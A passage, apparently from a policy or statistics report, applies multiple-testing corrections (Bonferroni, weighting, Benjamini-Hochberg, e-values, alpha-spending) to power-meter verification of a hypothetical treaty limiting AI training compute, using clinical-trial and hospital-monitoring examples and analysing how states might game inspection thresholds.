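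Putting unlike checks into one family can also mislead. In *Simultaneous inference*, Efron (2008) reanalysed brain scans of six dyslexic and six other children, comparing the two groups at 15,443 locations. He limited the share of findings that were false instead of the chance of any false finding, but the difficulty is similar. When he analysed all the locations together, he found 198 significant ones, nine of them in the back half of the brain. When he analysed the halves separately, he found 281 in the front and none in the back. In a treaty, a large batch of seal checks could similarly distort the standard for power readings, so there is a case for giving each type of check its own family and its own part of L.

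### Adding and splitting sites

A state can exploit a family-wise limit by declaring unimportant sites, because each one raises the threshold for all its sites. If a small state with five data centers and a limit of 5% per state and year declares 45 more sites, its checks rise from 60 to 600 a year and the threshold rises from 3.14 to 3.76 standard deviations. The chance of catching the 0.4-megawatt job at one of the original five sites then drops from 80% to 59%. If clusters just above the 16-chip limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues count as sites, the chips for 45 of them would cost about $25 million at 2025 prices, compared with over $300 million for the chips in one 10-megawatt data center.

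If the family of tests covers the whole treaty, extra sites in one country loosen scrutiny in every country. The effect is smaller, because the threshold rises slowly once it is high. Doubling the number of sites to 400 lowers the detection probability from 27% to 23%. Still, another state's harmless sites would leave honest states with weaker verification.

Splitting a site has similar effects. Suppose the small state registers the ten buildings of one large campus as ten sites, again without moving any chips. It now has 14 sites and 168 checks a year, so the detection probability falls from 80% to 71%. With a limit per site, the threshold would stay at 2.64 standard deviations, but the campus would have ten families instead of one, and its expected number of false alarms would rise from 0.05 to 0.5 a year.

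The operator may gain even more from the extra meters by spreading the hidden job over all ten buildings, at 0.04 megawatts each. If each meter has the same error as the old one, the state's new threshold gives about a 1% chance of an alarm at any of the buildings in a given month. Inspectors would do better to keep one meter on the line that supplies the whole campus.

A method from genetics partly addresses the problem of splitting. Neighbouring genetic variants often give correlated results, and *Revisiting the genome-wide significance threshold for common variant GWAS* describes dividing L by an *effective number* of independent tests, which is lower than the actual number. Ten buildings with a shared calibration might then count as three or four sites. But someone has to estimate the correlation, and a state that wanted looser scrutiny would argue that its buildings were independent.

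A simpler defence is to set α in the treaty, based on an assumed number of checks, and keep it the same when that number changes. New sites then bring more false alarms but don't change scrutiny of the existing sites. This removes the incentive to add unnecessary sites, but the family-wise rate is no longer fixed.

### Unequal budgets

The union bound allows α to differ between checks, as long as the values add up to L. In the notation of Roeder and Wasserman's *Genome-Wide Significance Levels and Weighted Hypothesis Testing* (2009), check j gets a weight w<sub>j</sub> and raises an alarm if its p-value is at most w<sub>j</sub>L/m. The weights can't be negative and must average one.

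Suppose 20 of the 200 data centers hold most of the computing power. Inspectors give them a weight of 5.5 and the other 180 a weight of 0.5, so the average weight is one. With a 5% limit for the whole treaty, the chance of catching the 0.4-megawatt job rises from 27% to 41% at the large sites and falls only to 23% at the others. Roeder and Wasserman prove more generally that if a few tests have large weights and the rest have weights close to one, good guesses about where to put the large weights raise the chance of detection a lot, while bad guesses lower it very little.

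Weighting sites by declared computing power would largely defeat padding. If the small state has five data centers of 10,000 chips each and adds 45 clusters of 17 chips, the original sites keep 98.5% of their error budget. Splitting a campus is harder to deal with. If a campus becomes ten equal sites, the state's other sites keep their budgets, but each building gets only a tenth of the campus's budget. The chance of catching a 0.4-megawatt job in one building then falls to 59%, below the 71% with equal weights.

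Weighting also creates a strategic problem that geneticists don't have, because operators can respond to the weights. An operator that knows inspectors give small sites little weight will prefer to hide chips at a site it has declared as small. A minimum weight, such as the 0.5 above, limits this advantage. The inspectors would also have to fix the weights before seeing the readings, or the limit on the chance of any false alarm might no longer hold.

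### The case against correcting

Some scientists reject corrections of this kind altogether. The usual statement of their view is Rothman's *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* (1990), written for epidemiologists. Correction reduces false findings but makes researchers miss more real ones, and Rothman saw no good reason to prefer missed findings to false ones. He argued that routine correction rests on a "universal null hypothesis" that chance is the default explanation for whatever researchers observe, whereas science assumes that nature has regularities to discover. He concluded that researchers should follow up leads even if some turn out to be wrong.

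Frane replies that the danger remains even if some null hypotheses are false, because two true ones are enough to nearly double the chance of a false finding. He gives the example of a drug that regulators would approve if it beat a placebo on any one of five outcomes. Without correction, a useless drug would have about a 23% chance of approval. To reduce missed findings, he recommends collecting more data, which in a treaty would mean better meters or averaging over longer periods.

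In treaty verification, the universal null hypothesis is that everybody complies. This is reasonable, and it is what the treaty exists to bring about, so that part of Rothman's argument has little force here. His point about leads is much stronger. Most alarms should result only in a few questions to the operator or perhaps a visit, and missing a real violation seems worse than causing these inconveniences.

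Greenland and Hofman reject both extremes. They recommend working out which costs a method implicitly assumes, and the example treaty allows a rough calculation. To minimise the average cost of errors, inspectors should raise an alarm when

Raising an alarm does less expected harm than not raising one when the likelihood of the reading with a violation, divided by its likelihood without one, is greater than the odds of compliance multiplied by the ratio of the harm from a false alarm to the harm from a missed violation.

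For a shift of four standard deviations, the left-hand side at a threshold of z is e<sup>4z − 8</sup>. We assume that one report in 24,000, on average, conceals such a violation. A threshold of 2.33 is then best if a missed violation is about 6,500 times as bad as a false alarm, and a threshold of 3.93 is best if it is about ten times as bad. For 4.60 to be best, a false alarm has to be 1.4 times as bad as a missed violation, or 14 times as bad if violations were ten times as common.

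Missing a hidden job is very likely worse than wasting a few days of an inspector's time. A false public accusation might be worse than a missed job if it led a major power to leave the treaty. On these numbers, a 5% family-wise limit for the whole treaty doesn't make sense for raw flags, though it might for accusations. The parties may disagree about how harmful each error is, since one government risks being falsely accused while its rival fears a secret training run. Greenland and Hofman expect such disputes to persist, because people with different stakes will prefer different methods.

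Weighing costs can still lead to a strict correction. *A model of multiple hypothesis testing* (2021) derives corrections from the costs and incentives of researchers, who could otherwise profit from testing many hypotheses and publishing the false positives. In the paper's application, the correction is only slightly less strict than Šidák's. An inspectorate has different incentives, as long as nobody rewards it for the number of alarms it raises.

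### Allowing a few false alarms

As a compromise, Lehmann and Romano propose tolerating up to k − 1 false alarms in the family and limiting the probability of k or more. With k = 1, that probability is the ordinary family-wise rate. A simple rule is to set α at kL/m, which is k times Bonferroni's value. The expected number of false alarms is then at most kL. By Markov's inequality, the chance of k or more false alarms is at most the expected number divided by k, so it is at most kL/k = L. Like Bonferroni's rule, this rule works under any dependence among the tests.

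Suppose the parties to the example treaty will accept nine false alarms in ten years but want at most a 5% chance of ten or more. With k = 10, α is 0.002% and the threshold is 4.10 standard deviations. Inspectors then detect the 0.4-megawatt job 46% of the time, up from 27%. Allowing a 5% chance of any false alarm in each year gives the same threshold.

If the checks were independent, this rule would be far more cautious than necessary. The expected number of false alarms would be 0.5, and the chance of ten or more would be less than one in a billion. *On Stepwise Control of the Generalized Familywise Error Rate* (2008) notes that more powerful rules exist for independent tests. Under a Poisson distribution, inspectors could accept an average of 5.4 false alarms before the chance of ten or more reached 5%. That would put the threshold at 3.51 standard deviations and the detection probability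 at 69%.

The extra caution protects against false alarms that share a cause. Lehmann and Romano show that their simple rule reaches its limit exactly when false alarms occur k at a time or not at all, much as they do after a faulty firmware update. A treaty that assumed false alarms were independent to gain the extra 23 percentage points could exceed its limit after one such update.

Tolerating up to k − 1 false alarms also makes individual alarms harder to interpret. Hemerik notes that inspectors could accuse k − 1 sites at random without breaking the limit. With k = 4 and five alarms, they could not be sure that most of the five were real. The gain can also be tiny. In data on house sales in Ames, Iowa, Hemerik tested 279 possible influences on the price. The Bonferroni and Holm rules each identified 36, and allowing up to four false findings added one more. He generally prefers to limit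 the proportion of findings that are false, which allows more errors only when there are more findings.

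## Limiting the share of alarms that are false

Hospital ratings show why the share of alarms that are false matters. The American HealthGrades system gives a hospital one star if its results are worse than 95% of the results that chance alone would produce, so about 5% of perfectly average hospitals should get one star by chance. In practice, 10% to 15% of all hospitals do. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2012) concludes that between a third and a half of the hospitals given one star are probably there by chance.

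### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

*Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) introduced the *false discovery rate*, a formal error rate based on this share. It is the expected value of V/R, where R is the number of alarms in a family of checks, V is the number of false ones, and V/R counts as zero if there are no alarms.

To keep this rate at or below a limit q, inspectors sort the m p-values from smallest to largest and find the highest rank i at which

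p<sub>(i)</sub> ≤ iq/m.

They raise an alarm at that site and at every site with a smaller p-value. Suppose that in one month of the example treaty, the five smallest of the 200 p-values are those below, the rest are spread evenly between 0.006 and 1, and q is 10%:

| Rank | p-value | Reading above declaration (MW) | Benjamini-Hochberg cutoff | Bonferroni cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00008 | 0.38 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
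| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.34 | 0.0010 | 0.0005 |
| 3 | 0.0011 | 0.31 | 0.0015 | 0.0005 |
| 4 | 0.0019 | 0.29 | 0.0020 | 0.0005 |
| 5 | 0.006 | 0.25 | 0.0025 | 0.0005 |

The fourth p-value is the last to meet its cutoff, so the procedure flags four sites. Bonferroni's and Holm's rules each flag two. A fixed α of 1% flags all five.

A site can be flagged even if its p-value is above its own cutoff. If the third p-value were 0.0017, it would be above its cutoff of 0.0015, but inspectors would still flag all four sites because the fourth p-value would pass. If the fourth were then 0.0021, they would flag only two. The third operator's alarm would therefore depend on a meter at another operator's data center, which would be hard to explain to the third operator.

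The cutoffs come from an estimate of the share of alarms that are false. If inspectors flag every site with a p-value up to t, they should expect at most 200t false alarms. With t at 0.0019, the estimate is 0.38 false alarms among four flagged sites, or 9.5%. Adding the fifth site raises t to 0.006 and the estimate to 1.2 false alarms among five, or 24%. Benjamini and Hochberg show that their procedure flags as many sites as possible while keeping the estimated share within the limit. They also prove that for independent tests, the false discovery rate is at most q times the proportion of innocent checks.

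The paper that introduced the new procedure applies it to a trial of two treatments for heart attacks in 421 patients, with 15 comparisons of outcomes after treatment. Three differences were significant under Bonferroni's rule at 5%. The new procedure added a fourth, a reduction in deaths with a p-value of 0.0095, which the trial report had included without correcting for the number of comparisons.

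### When sites share errors

The original proof assumes that the p-values from innocent sites are independent. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The control of the false discovery rate in multiple testing under dependency*, proved that the limit also holds under a form of positive dependence. Roughly, a low p-value at an innocent site must not make low p-values elsewhere less likely. Normally distributed meter errors with positive correlations meet this condition if inspectors look only for readings that are too high. The limit therefore still holds with the shared calibration instrument from the earlier example.

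Correlated readings can still be a serious problem for whoever pays the investigators. In the extreme case where all 200 readings always move together and everyone complies, the p-values are identical, and the procedure flags all 200 sites whenever the common value is 0.1 or less. That happens in 10% of months, so the false discovery rate is exactly 10%, but there are on average 20 false alarms a month. A fixed α of 1% would produce two. If the reference instrument contributes only half of the variance, as in the earlier example, the procedure produces roughly two a month, about as many as with no correction. Nearly all of them come in two or three of the 120 months.

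For other kinds of dependence, Benjamini and Yekutieli's correction divides q by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, which is about 5.9 for 200 sites. The first cutoff in the table falls to 0.000085 and the fourth to 0.00034, so only one site gets an alarm. Bonferroni's rule flags two sites and also works under any dependence. By limiting the chance of any false alarm, it also limits the false discovery rate. With 200 sites, the corrected cutoffs are more lenient than Bonferroni's only from the sixth rank on, so the correction seems of little use for a treaty with few expected violations.

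*False discovery rate control with e-values* (Wang and Ramdas, 2020) avoids the correction by replacing p-values with *e-values*. An e-value is a non-negative score that averages at most one if the site is innocent, so a high score is evidence of a violation. One example is the likelihood ratio from the earlier cost calculation, which is e<sup>4z − 8</sup> for a hidden job of 0.4 megawatts and a reading z standard deviations above the declaration.

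Inspectors sort the e-values from largest to smallest, find the last rank i at which the e-value is at least m/(iq), here 2,000/i, and flag every site up to that rank. If they flag R sites, each has an e-value of at least m/(qR). Each innocent site among them adds 1/R to the false share, which is at most q/m times its e-value. Innocent e-values average at most one, so the expected false share, summed over all the innocent sites, is at most q. This bound holds regardless of how the sites are related.

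In the example month, the largest e-value is about 1,200 and the second about 220. The method would flag one site if the largest were at least 2,000, or two if the second were at least 1,000, so it flags none. Because the distribution of innocent readings is known here, Wang and Ramdas's method lets inspectors at least double the e-values before comparing them with these thresholds, which is enough to flag one site. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) notes that the basic version often has a false discovery rate far below its limit and misses violations as a result.

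According to *Active multiple testing with proxy p-values and e-values* (2025), every procedure that limits the false discovery rate is a version of this method with suitable e-values. The method also tolerates small mistakes. If e-values average 1.2 when there is no violation, because somebody has misjudged the meters, the limit on the false discovery rate rises from 10% to at most 12%. *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes* (2025) extends the method to evidence that accumulates over time.

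### When almost everyone complies

If every party complies, every alarm is false. The share V/R is then 100% in a month with alarms and zero in a month without. Its average, the false discovery rate, therefore equals the chance of at least one false alarm, which is the family-wise error rate.

With independent checks and a monthly limit of 10%, the example treaty would have about twelve months with a false alarm in ten years. Some of those months would have more than one, for a total of about 15 false alarms. A fixed α of 1% would give 240 false alarms, and Bonferroni's rule at 10% a month would give about twelve.

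The 10% limit on the share of alarms that are false applies to a monthly average, in which months with no alarms count as zeros. The limit can therefore hold even when most alarms over the ten years are false. If one operator hides a 0.4-megawatt job for one month in that period, the treaty body can expect about 15 false alarms and 0.8 correct ones, so around 95% of its alarms will be false. Diplomats who hear "at most 10% of alarms are false" will probably think the limit covers all the alarms they receive.

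Limiting the average share of alarms that are false, counting only months with alarms, would be closer to what the diplomats want. Benjamini and Hochberg considered this kind of limit and rejected it because when every tested effect is absent, the share is always 100% and no procedure can reduce it. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2026) finds the same difficulty in continuous monitoring. If nothing is ever wrong and a system is bound to raise an alarm eventually, its first alarm will be false, however long it takes.

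The advantage over Bonferroni's rule depends on how many sites are cheating. For hidden jobs of 0.4 megawatts and a limit of 10% a month:

| Violators among 200 sites | Chance of catching each, Benjamini-Hochberg | Chance of catching each, Bonferroni | Expected false alarms that month, Benjamini-Hochberg | Expected false alarms that month, Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.12 | 0.10 |
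| 1 | 77% | 76% | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 88% | 76% | 0.6 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 95% | 76% | 2 | 0.09 |

The gain is one percentage point with one violator and much larger with 20, but if a treaty had 20 violators in one month, the violations would matter more than the choice of statistical procedure. The method came from fields in which researchers expect many real effects. Spiegelhalter and colleagues give the same reason for using it on hospitals. Many hospitals differ from the standard, so it makes little sense to guard against even one false alarm. A treaty that works, by contrast, has few violators, if any.

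### Trivial discrepancies

The procedure counts an alarm as correct if the declaration was wrong, even if the mistake was harmless. Suppose inspectors buy better power meters, whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.01 megawatts, and 40 operators forget to declare 0.06 megawatts of office heating. The meter at each of these sites reads about six standard deviations above the declared power, so all 40 sites trigger alarms.

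The 40 alarms also loosen the cutoffs for the other 160 sites, whose declarations are accurate. The last cutoff that a p-value meets is now around 0.02 instead of 0.0005, so those sites produce about 3.5 false alarms a month. If all 200 declarations were accurate, the procedure would produce 0.12 a month in total. A fixed α of 1% would produce only 1.6 at the same 160 sites. The procedure still meets its limit, because 3.5 false alarms among 43 or 44 is about 8%. But nobody was hiding a forbidden job, so the treaty body would regard all 43 or 44 alarms as false.

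A state could also exploit this to create confusion. It could make many small, harmless errors in its own declarations to increase the number of false alarms in other countries, then cite those alarms as evidence that the system doesn't work.

Hospital data have the same problem. Spiegelhalter and colleagues note that measures based on very many patients can show statistically significant differences of no practical importance. One of their solutions is to test whether a hospital is worse than a level that is just tolerable, instead of whether it is worse than average. Treaty inspectors could similarly test whether a site draws at least 0.1 megawatts more than it declared. With the better meters, this would remove the office-heating alarms and still catch a hidden job of 0.3 megawatts almost every time. But with the original meters, the chance of catching a 0.4-megawatt job at Bonferroni's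 monthly cutoff would fall from 76% to 39%.

### The state that gets the alarm

A government accused of cheating will want to know how likely the alarm against it is to be false. The false discovery rate doesn't give that probability because it is an average over all alarms.

Suppose the largest state hides big jobs at 18 of its 120 data centers, and all other sites in the treaty comply. The 18 readings are so extreme that inspectors catch them all. These alarms raise the last cutoff to about 0.01, and inspectors can expect about two false alarms besides the 18 correct ones. The false discovery rate is about 9%, within the limit. But every alarm in the seven other states is false, and the chance of at least one is better than even. If everyone complied, that chance would be at most 5%.

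Benjamini and Hochberg acknowledge that their procedure gives only weak control of the chance of any false alarm. It limits that chance when every state complies, but honest states lose this protection once another state cheats.

Alarms in the same batch can also differ greatly in strength. In the example month, the estimated false share for the four alarms together was 9.5%. Among 200 innocent sites, an average of 0.016 p-values would fall below the smallest one, 0.00008, by chance, and 0.16 would fall between the third and the fourth. On this rough measure, the fourth site's alarm is about ten times as easy to explain by chance as the first site's. The government responsible for the fourth site could fairly object if the treaty body described both alarms as "at most 10% likely to be false".

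Applying the procedure to each state separately solves part of this problem, because violations in the largest state would then have no effect on the cutoffs in the other seven. But each of the eight states would have its own 10% chance of a false alarm every month. If all of them complied and the checks were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm somewhere in a given month would be 57%, so the false discovery rate for the treaty as a whole would also be 57%. Over ten years, states would have to answer for a false alarm about 96 times, compared with about 15 false alarms in total when all sites are in one family.

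The parties could divide the 10% equally, giving each state 1.25%. The first cutoff would then be 0.0025 in a state with five data centers and 0.0001 in the state with 120. A family-wise limit for each state produces the same imbalance.

Grouping checks by type, such as power readings and seals, is easier to defend, but the treaty would still need a limit on the total number of false alarms across all groups.

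### Choosing where to inspect

These objections matter much less if an alarm leads only to a visit. Benjamini and Hochberg recommend their method for screening, for example when a drug company tests many chemicals and examines the promising ones more closely. A few false leads are acceptable at this stage, but too many would burden the second round of tests.

Inspectors could rank the sites by p-value each month and use the estimated false share to decide how far down the list to go. Visiting the first four sites in the example would waste about 0.4 visits on average, and adding the fifth would raise this to 1.2. Since a missed violation is probably much worse than a wasted trip, the fifth visit may well be worthwhile even though it pushes the estimated false share above the 10% limit. If the inspectorate has staff for exactly five visits a month, it can visit the top five. The false discovery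 rate then doesn't affect the choice of sites, but it remains useful for planning and for explaining to governments why inspectors will find nothing on many visits.

Inspectors will often have other reasons to suspect a site, such as satellite images or a tip from a party's intelligence service. With Wang and Ramdas's method, they can narrow the list however they like before testing. If they pick 50 of the 200 sites, they must lower the limit for those 50 from 10% to 2.5%, which keeps the required e-values as high as before. The false discovery rate then stays within 10% even if they looked at the e-values while choosing.

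English health regulators have used rankings to decide where to inspect, though without a formal limit on false discoveries. Each National Health Service trust, a public body that runs hospitals or other services, declared whether it met a set of core standards. The regulator compared the declarations with other data, then inspected the 10% of trusts that seemed most likely to have declared falsely, plus a random sample of the rest. Spiegelhalter and colleagues report that in 2006, inspectors rejected 26% of the declarations they checked in the high-risk group and 13% in the random group.

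The comparison slightly favours the ranking. The statistician Sheila Bird pointed out in the published discussion that the regulator also chose which standards to check by risk in the first group and at random in the second, so the difference can't show how well it chose the trusts themselves. The difference does suggest that the data were useful for directing inspections, which nobody could have measured without the random visits. Relying on a ranking alone would still be risky, because the 13% represents many incorrect declarations at trusts that had not stood out.

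### Screening hospitals for high death rates

In *Statistical issues in the prospective monitoring of health outcomes across multiple units*, Marshall, Best and colleagues (2004) applied false discovery rates to yearly deaths at 169 hospital trusts in England and Wales from 1995 to 2000. They adjusted for factors such as patients' ages and diagnoses and kept a running total for each trust. Each year, they added the number of standard deviations by which deaths exceeded the expected number and subtracted one, resetting the total to zero if it became negative. A total above three triggered an alarm.

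Six trusts did so. Marshall and colleagues expected from simulations that at most about 8.6% of such alarms would be false and that about 17% of the trusts with truly high death rates would escape detection. They separately estimated that seven trusts had unusual death rates, which fits with six correct alarms and one miss. Unlike Benjamini and Hochberg, they fixed the threshold first and then estimated the false share. This estimate depends on how many trusts really are unusual. Seven out of 169 is about 4%, which corresponds to eight violators in the example treaty. If the treaty had no violators, all alarms at the same threshold would be false.

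Most of the work went into deciding what counts as normal. Even after the adjustments, the death counts varied about ten times as much as a Poisson distribution would predict. When Marshall and colleagues ignored this extra variation, some settings produced more than five times as many alarms. They also warned that a statistically correct alarm could be medically false if the cause was bad data or unusually ill patients. Similarly, undeclared office heating could set off a statistically correct alarm that is false for the treaty's purposes.

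The regulator later built a much larger system, which could follow about 1,200 groups of patients at each of 160 trusts, or nearly 200,000 running totals at once. Spiegelhalter and colleagues, who describe the system, preferred to convert each total into a p-value and limit the false discovery rate to 10%. But the cutoff then changed with the data, which was difficult to justify to a general audience. It usually came out near 0.001, so the regulator adopted that as a fixed threshold.

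The system produced about 30 alerts a quarter, which staff reviewed before deciding whether to contact the trust. If there were 200,000 valid p-values, about 200 totals would cross a threshold of 0.001 by chance at any time. There were fewer totals than that because the regulator combined groups with few patients, but the gap between 200 and 30 is large enough to suggest that the 10% figure was only a rough guide. Another discussant, Ian Hunt, complained that the paper left out how many moderate or developing problems the system would miss. He recommended merging related measures and dropping those unlikely to reveal anything serious.

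A moving cutoff would cause even more trouble for a treaty than it did for a health regulator. In the example month, a reading 0.29 megawatts above the declaration raises an alarm because three other sites have higher ones. In a month with no other unusual readings, the same operator could exceed its declaration by 0.32 megawatts without an alarm. If the parties fix the cutoff in advance, as the English regulator did, they lose the formal limit on the false discovery rate, but every operator will know which readings raise an alarm.

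## Dividing a lifetime error budget over the years

Because site reports arrive month by month, parties that accept a 5% chance of at least one false alarm over the life of the treaty have to decide beforehand how much of that 5% the inspectors may use each year. Dividing a fixed total error probability over successive looks or periods, on a schedule set in advance, is called *alpha-spending*.

Alpha-spending applies to two different problems, which Tian and Ramdas distinguish. In the first, inspectors look several times at growing evidence about a single claim, such as an operator's statement of which training job its chips ran last spring. Whether that claim is true does not change between looks. In the second, inspectors test a new claim in every period, such as the declared power for March and then for April. Each of these claims may be true or false regardless of the others, because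 an operator can comply in March and cheat in April.

### Several looks at one claim

Suppose inspectors doubt the declared training job and rerun parts of it on machines they trust, in five equal batches. After each batch, they pool all the results so far and raise an alarm if the two-sided p-value is below 5%. If the declaration is true, the chance that they have raised at least one false alarm is 5% after the first batch, 8.3% after the second, 10.7% after the third, 12.6% after the fourth and 14.2% after the fifth.

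Five independent tests would give 22.6%. The figure is lower here because the looks share data. If X<sub>i</sub> is the standardised result of batch i, the pooled result after k batches is

Z<sub>k</sub> = (X<sub>1</sub> + … + X<sub>k</sub>)/√k,

and the correlation between an earlier look j and a later look k is √(j/k). For the fourth and fifth looks that is 0.89, so if the fourth raises no alarm, the fifth usually won't either.

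The chance of a false alarm keeps growing with more looks. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson showed that ten looks raise a 5% error rate to nearly 20%, and that a cutoff of 1.07% at every look brings it back to 5%. Early looks are especially unreliable. In *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023) simulated a trial of a treatment with no effect. About 40% of the way through, 45 patients in one group had done well and 29 in the other, which gave a p-value of 0.042. At the end of the trial, the same gap of 16 patients gave a p-value of 0.212.

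In 1983 the statisticians Gordon Lan and David DeMets proposed controlling the total probability of a false alarm with a *spending function*, α*(t), where t is the fraction of the planned data that has arrived. The function rises from zero at the start to the full error budget at the end. At look k, inspectors may use α*(t<sub>k</sub>) − α*(t<sub>k−1</sub>) of the budget. They set the cutoff so that, if the declaration is true, the probability that the first alarm occurs at that look equals this amount.

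Only the spending function has to be fixed beforehand. *Programs for Computing Group Sequential Boundaries Using the Lan-DeMets Method* (1996) explains that the number and timing of the looks can change. This would help if an operator delayed access to its machines. However, *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* notes that the timing must not depend on the results. If inspectors hurried to the next look because the last one seemed suspicious, they would lose the guarantee on the lifetime error rate.

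Lan and DeMets gave functions that approximate two older schedules. For a budget L, the one modelled on Pocock's schedule is L ln(1 + (e − 1)t), which spends quickly at first. The one modelled on O'Brien and Fleming's is 2[1 − Φ(z/√t)], with z chosen so that the function reaches the full budget at t = 1. For a 5% budget that covers discrepancies in both directions, inspectors use 2.5% for each direction, which makes z 2.24. With five equally spaced looks, the schedules are:

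| Look | Pocock: p-value needed for an alarm | O'Brien-Fleming type: p-value needed | O'Brien-Fleming type: budget spent so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 0.08% | 0.08% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 0.74% | 0.76% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 2.2% | 2.4% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 4.2% | 5.0% |

The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial shows what the adjustment does in practice. Starting in 1978, it compared the drug propranolol with a placebo in 3,837 patients. At six meetings of its monitoring board, the difference in deaths was 1.68, 2.24, 2.37, 2.30, 2.34 and 2.82 standard deviations. An unadjusted 5% test, with its cutoff at 1.96, would have stopped the trial at the second meeting, after 77 deaths. *Programs for Computing Group Sequential Boundaries Using the Lan-DeMets Method* applies a spending function that distributes the 5% error probability evenly over calendar time. The cutoffs are then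 between 2.47 and 2.63, and the difference exceeds them only at the sixth meeting, in October 1981, when the trial actually stopped.

The O'Brien-Fleming schedule seems the better choice for a dispute over a past training job. It requires overwhelming evidence for an early accusation, and its final cutoff is almost as lenient as if inspectors had looked only once. Pocock's schedule makes more sense if the suspected job is still running and each month of delay matters.

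Neither schedule suits routine monitoring, because pooling assumes that the violation was there from the start. If an operator begins a hidden job in the fifth year that shifts that year's average power by four standard deviations, the five-year average shifts by only 4/√5, or about 1.8, of its own standard deviations. That is below even the lowest cutoff in the table.

### A new claim every year

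When every period brings a new claim, the rule is

α<sub>i</sub> = L × γ<sub>i</sub>,

where L is the lifetime budget (statisticians usually write α for it), α<sub>i</sub> is the share for period i, and the weights γ<sub>i</sub> are fixed in advance, can't be negative and add up to one. By the union bound, the chance of any false alarm is then at most L, whatever the dependence between periods. Bonferroni's rule is the special case of equal weights. The list of weights can also be infinitely long, so the rule doesn't require an end date.

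Take a 5% budget for the ten years of the example treaty. Each year's share covers 2,400 checks, which divide it equally. One option is to give every year 0.5%. Another is to spend half of the remaining budget each year, so that year one gets 2.5% and year ten gets 0.005%. The detection probabilities below are again for one month of a hidden 0.4-megawatt job:

| Year | Equal shares: budget | Equal shares: detection | Halving: budget | Halving: detection |
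|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 27% | 2.5% | 40% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 27% | 1.25% | 34% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 27% | 0.63% | 29% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 27% | 0.31% | 24% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 27% | 0.16% | 20% |
| 7 | 0.5% | 27% | 0.04% | 13% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 27% | 0.005% | 7% |

Halving gives a geometric series, the type of schedule that *Continuous Monitoring via Repeated Significance* (2024) explores for tests with no fixed end. Yao, Robertson and Jaki (2026) mention a slower schedule, with weights proportional to i<sup>−1.6</sup>, in *Online Control of the Family-wise Error Rate (FWER) for Multi-stage Platform Trials*. In the example treaty, these weights would make the detection probability 39% in year one and 15% in year ten, leaving 18% of the budget for later years.

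An inspectorate may also have several investigations open at once, each with its own series of looks. Yao and colleagues study the medical equivalent, trials that new treatments can join at any time. Their procedure gives each treatment a share of the total error budget and spreads that share over the treatment's interim looks. It counts a treatment as occupying a place in the schedule until there is a final decision on it. A treaty body could treat open investigations the same way, although the proof assumes that the tests are independent.

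### The patient violator

The halving schedule gives a state that intends to cheat a reason to wait. The state knows the schedule from the treaty, and the chance of detecting one month of its job falls from 40% to 7% by year ten. A job that runs for all of year ten has a 43% chance of escaping detection, compared with 2% under equal shares. Yao and colleagues criticise plain alpha-spending because later tests get lower error levels. This is a bigger problem for a treaty than for a drug trial, because a state can time its cheating to exploit the lower levels, while later treatments in a trial aren't timed that way.

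Waiting helps a state less when the violation is large. The alarm threshold rises from 0.43 megawatts in year one to 0.55 in year ten, so a state that waits can hide about 120 more H100-class chips at the same risk. Even in year ten, a hidden job of 0.8 megawatts has a 99% chance of being detected within one month. The schedule matters most for jobs close to the threshold, or for a state that can divide a large job among many sites.

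Equal shares are the simplest remedy, because no year is then better for cheating than another. They also give the highest average detection over the ten years, 27% compared with 20% under halving. Each addition to a year's budget improves detection less than the one before, so moving budget from a year with less to a year with more always lowers the average. But equal shares need a fixed end date, because if the parties extend the treaty after ten years, no budget is left for year eleven. If the number of sites grows, each year's share must also be split among more checks. At 10% growth a year, detection drops to 22% by year ten.

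A second remedy is to renew the budget at every review conference, which the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty hold every five years. If each five-year cycle of the example treaty had its own 5%, divided equally, each year would get 1% and detection would rise to 32%. The improvement comes entirely from the larger total budget. The chance of a false alarm could reach 10% over two cycles and 30% over six, so the parties would have to state the limit as 5% per cycle. Halving the budget each year within a cycle would again make the last year before a conference the best time to cheat. Renewal should also be automatic, because if it needed a consensus, a state planning to cheat could block it and leave the inspectors with no budget.

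The inspectorate could instead keep the schedule secret. It would draw the order of the yearly shares at random and leave a sealed copy with a third party, so governments could check afterwards that nobody had changed it. The error limit would still hold, because the weights would not depend on the data. But if the secret shares are the ten from the halving schedule in random order, a state that picks its year blindly faces an average detection probability of 20%, which is worse for the inspectors than publishing equal shares. Honest operators would also not know which readings raise an alarm. Secrecy seems worthwhile only if the parties have another reason to divide the budget unequally. One possible reason is that training methods improve, so the same hidden power is more dangerous in year ten. In that case, there would be reason to make the shares rise over time.

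### Earning budget back

Some rules increase the budget for later tests after an alarm. The mildest, which Tian and Ramdas call online fallback, gives later tests the share of the budget assigned to the test that raised the alarm. If the year-two tests in the halving schedule raise an alarm, their 1.25% becomes available again in year three. The chance of at least one false alarm stays within the limit because a correct alarm uses up none of the error budget, and once a false alarm has occurred, later ones don't add to that chance. This holds however the tests depend on one another, but in Tian and Ramdas's simulations online fallback detected barely more real effects than plain alpha-spending unless those effects came close together at the start.

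Rules that limit the false discovery rate can be more generous, because they allow a fixed share of alarms to be false, so the number allowed grows with each alarm. Dean Foster and Robert Stine introduced the idea in 2008 as *alpha-investing*. Inspectors start with an allowance called "wealth"; each test uses some of it, and each alarm adds some back. *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series* (Rebjock, Kurt and colleagues, 2021) describes several later versions, of which LORD is the easiest to follow.

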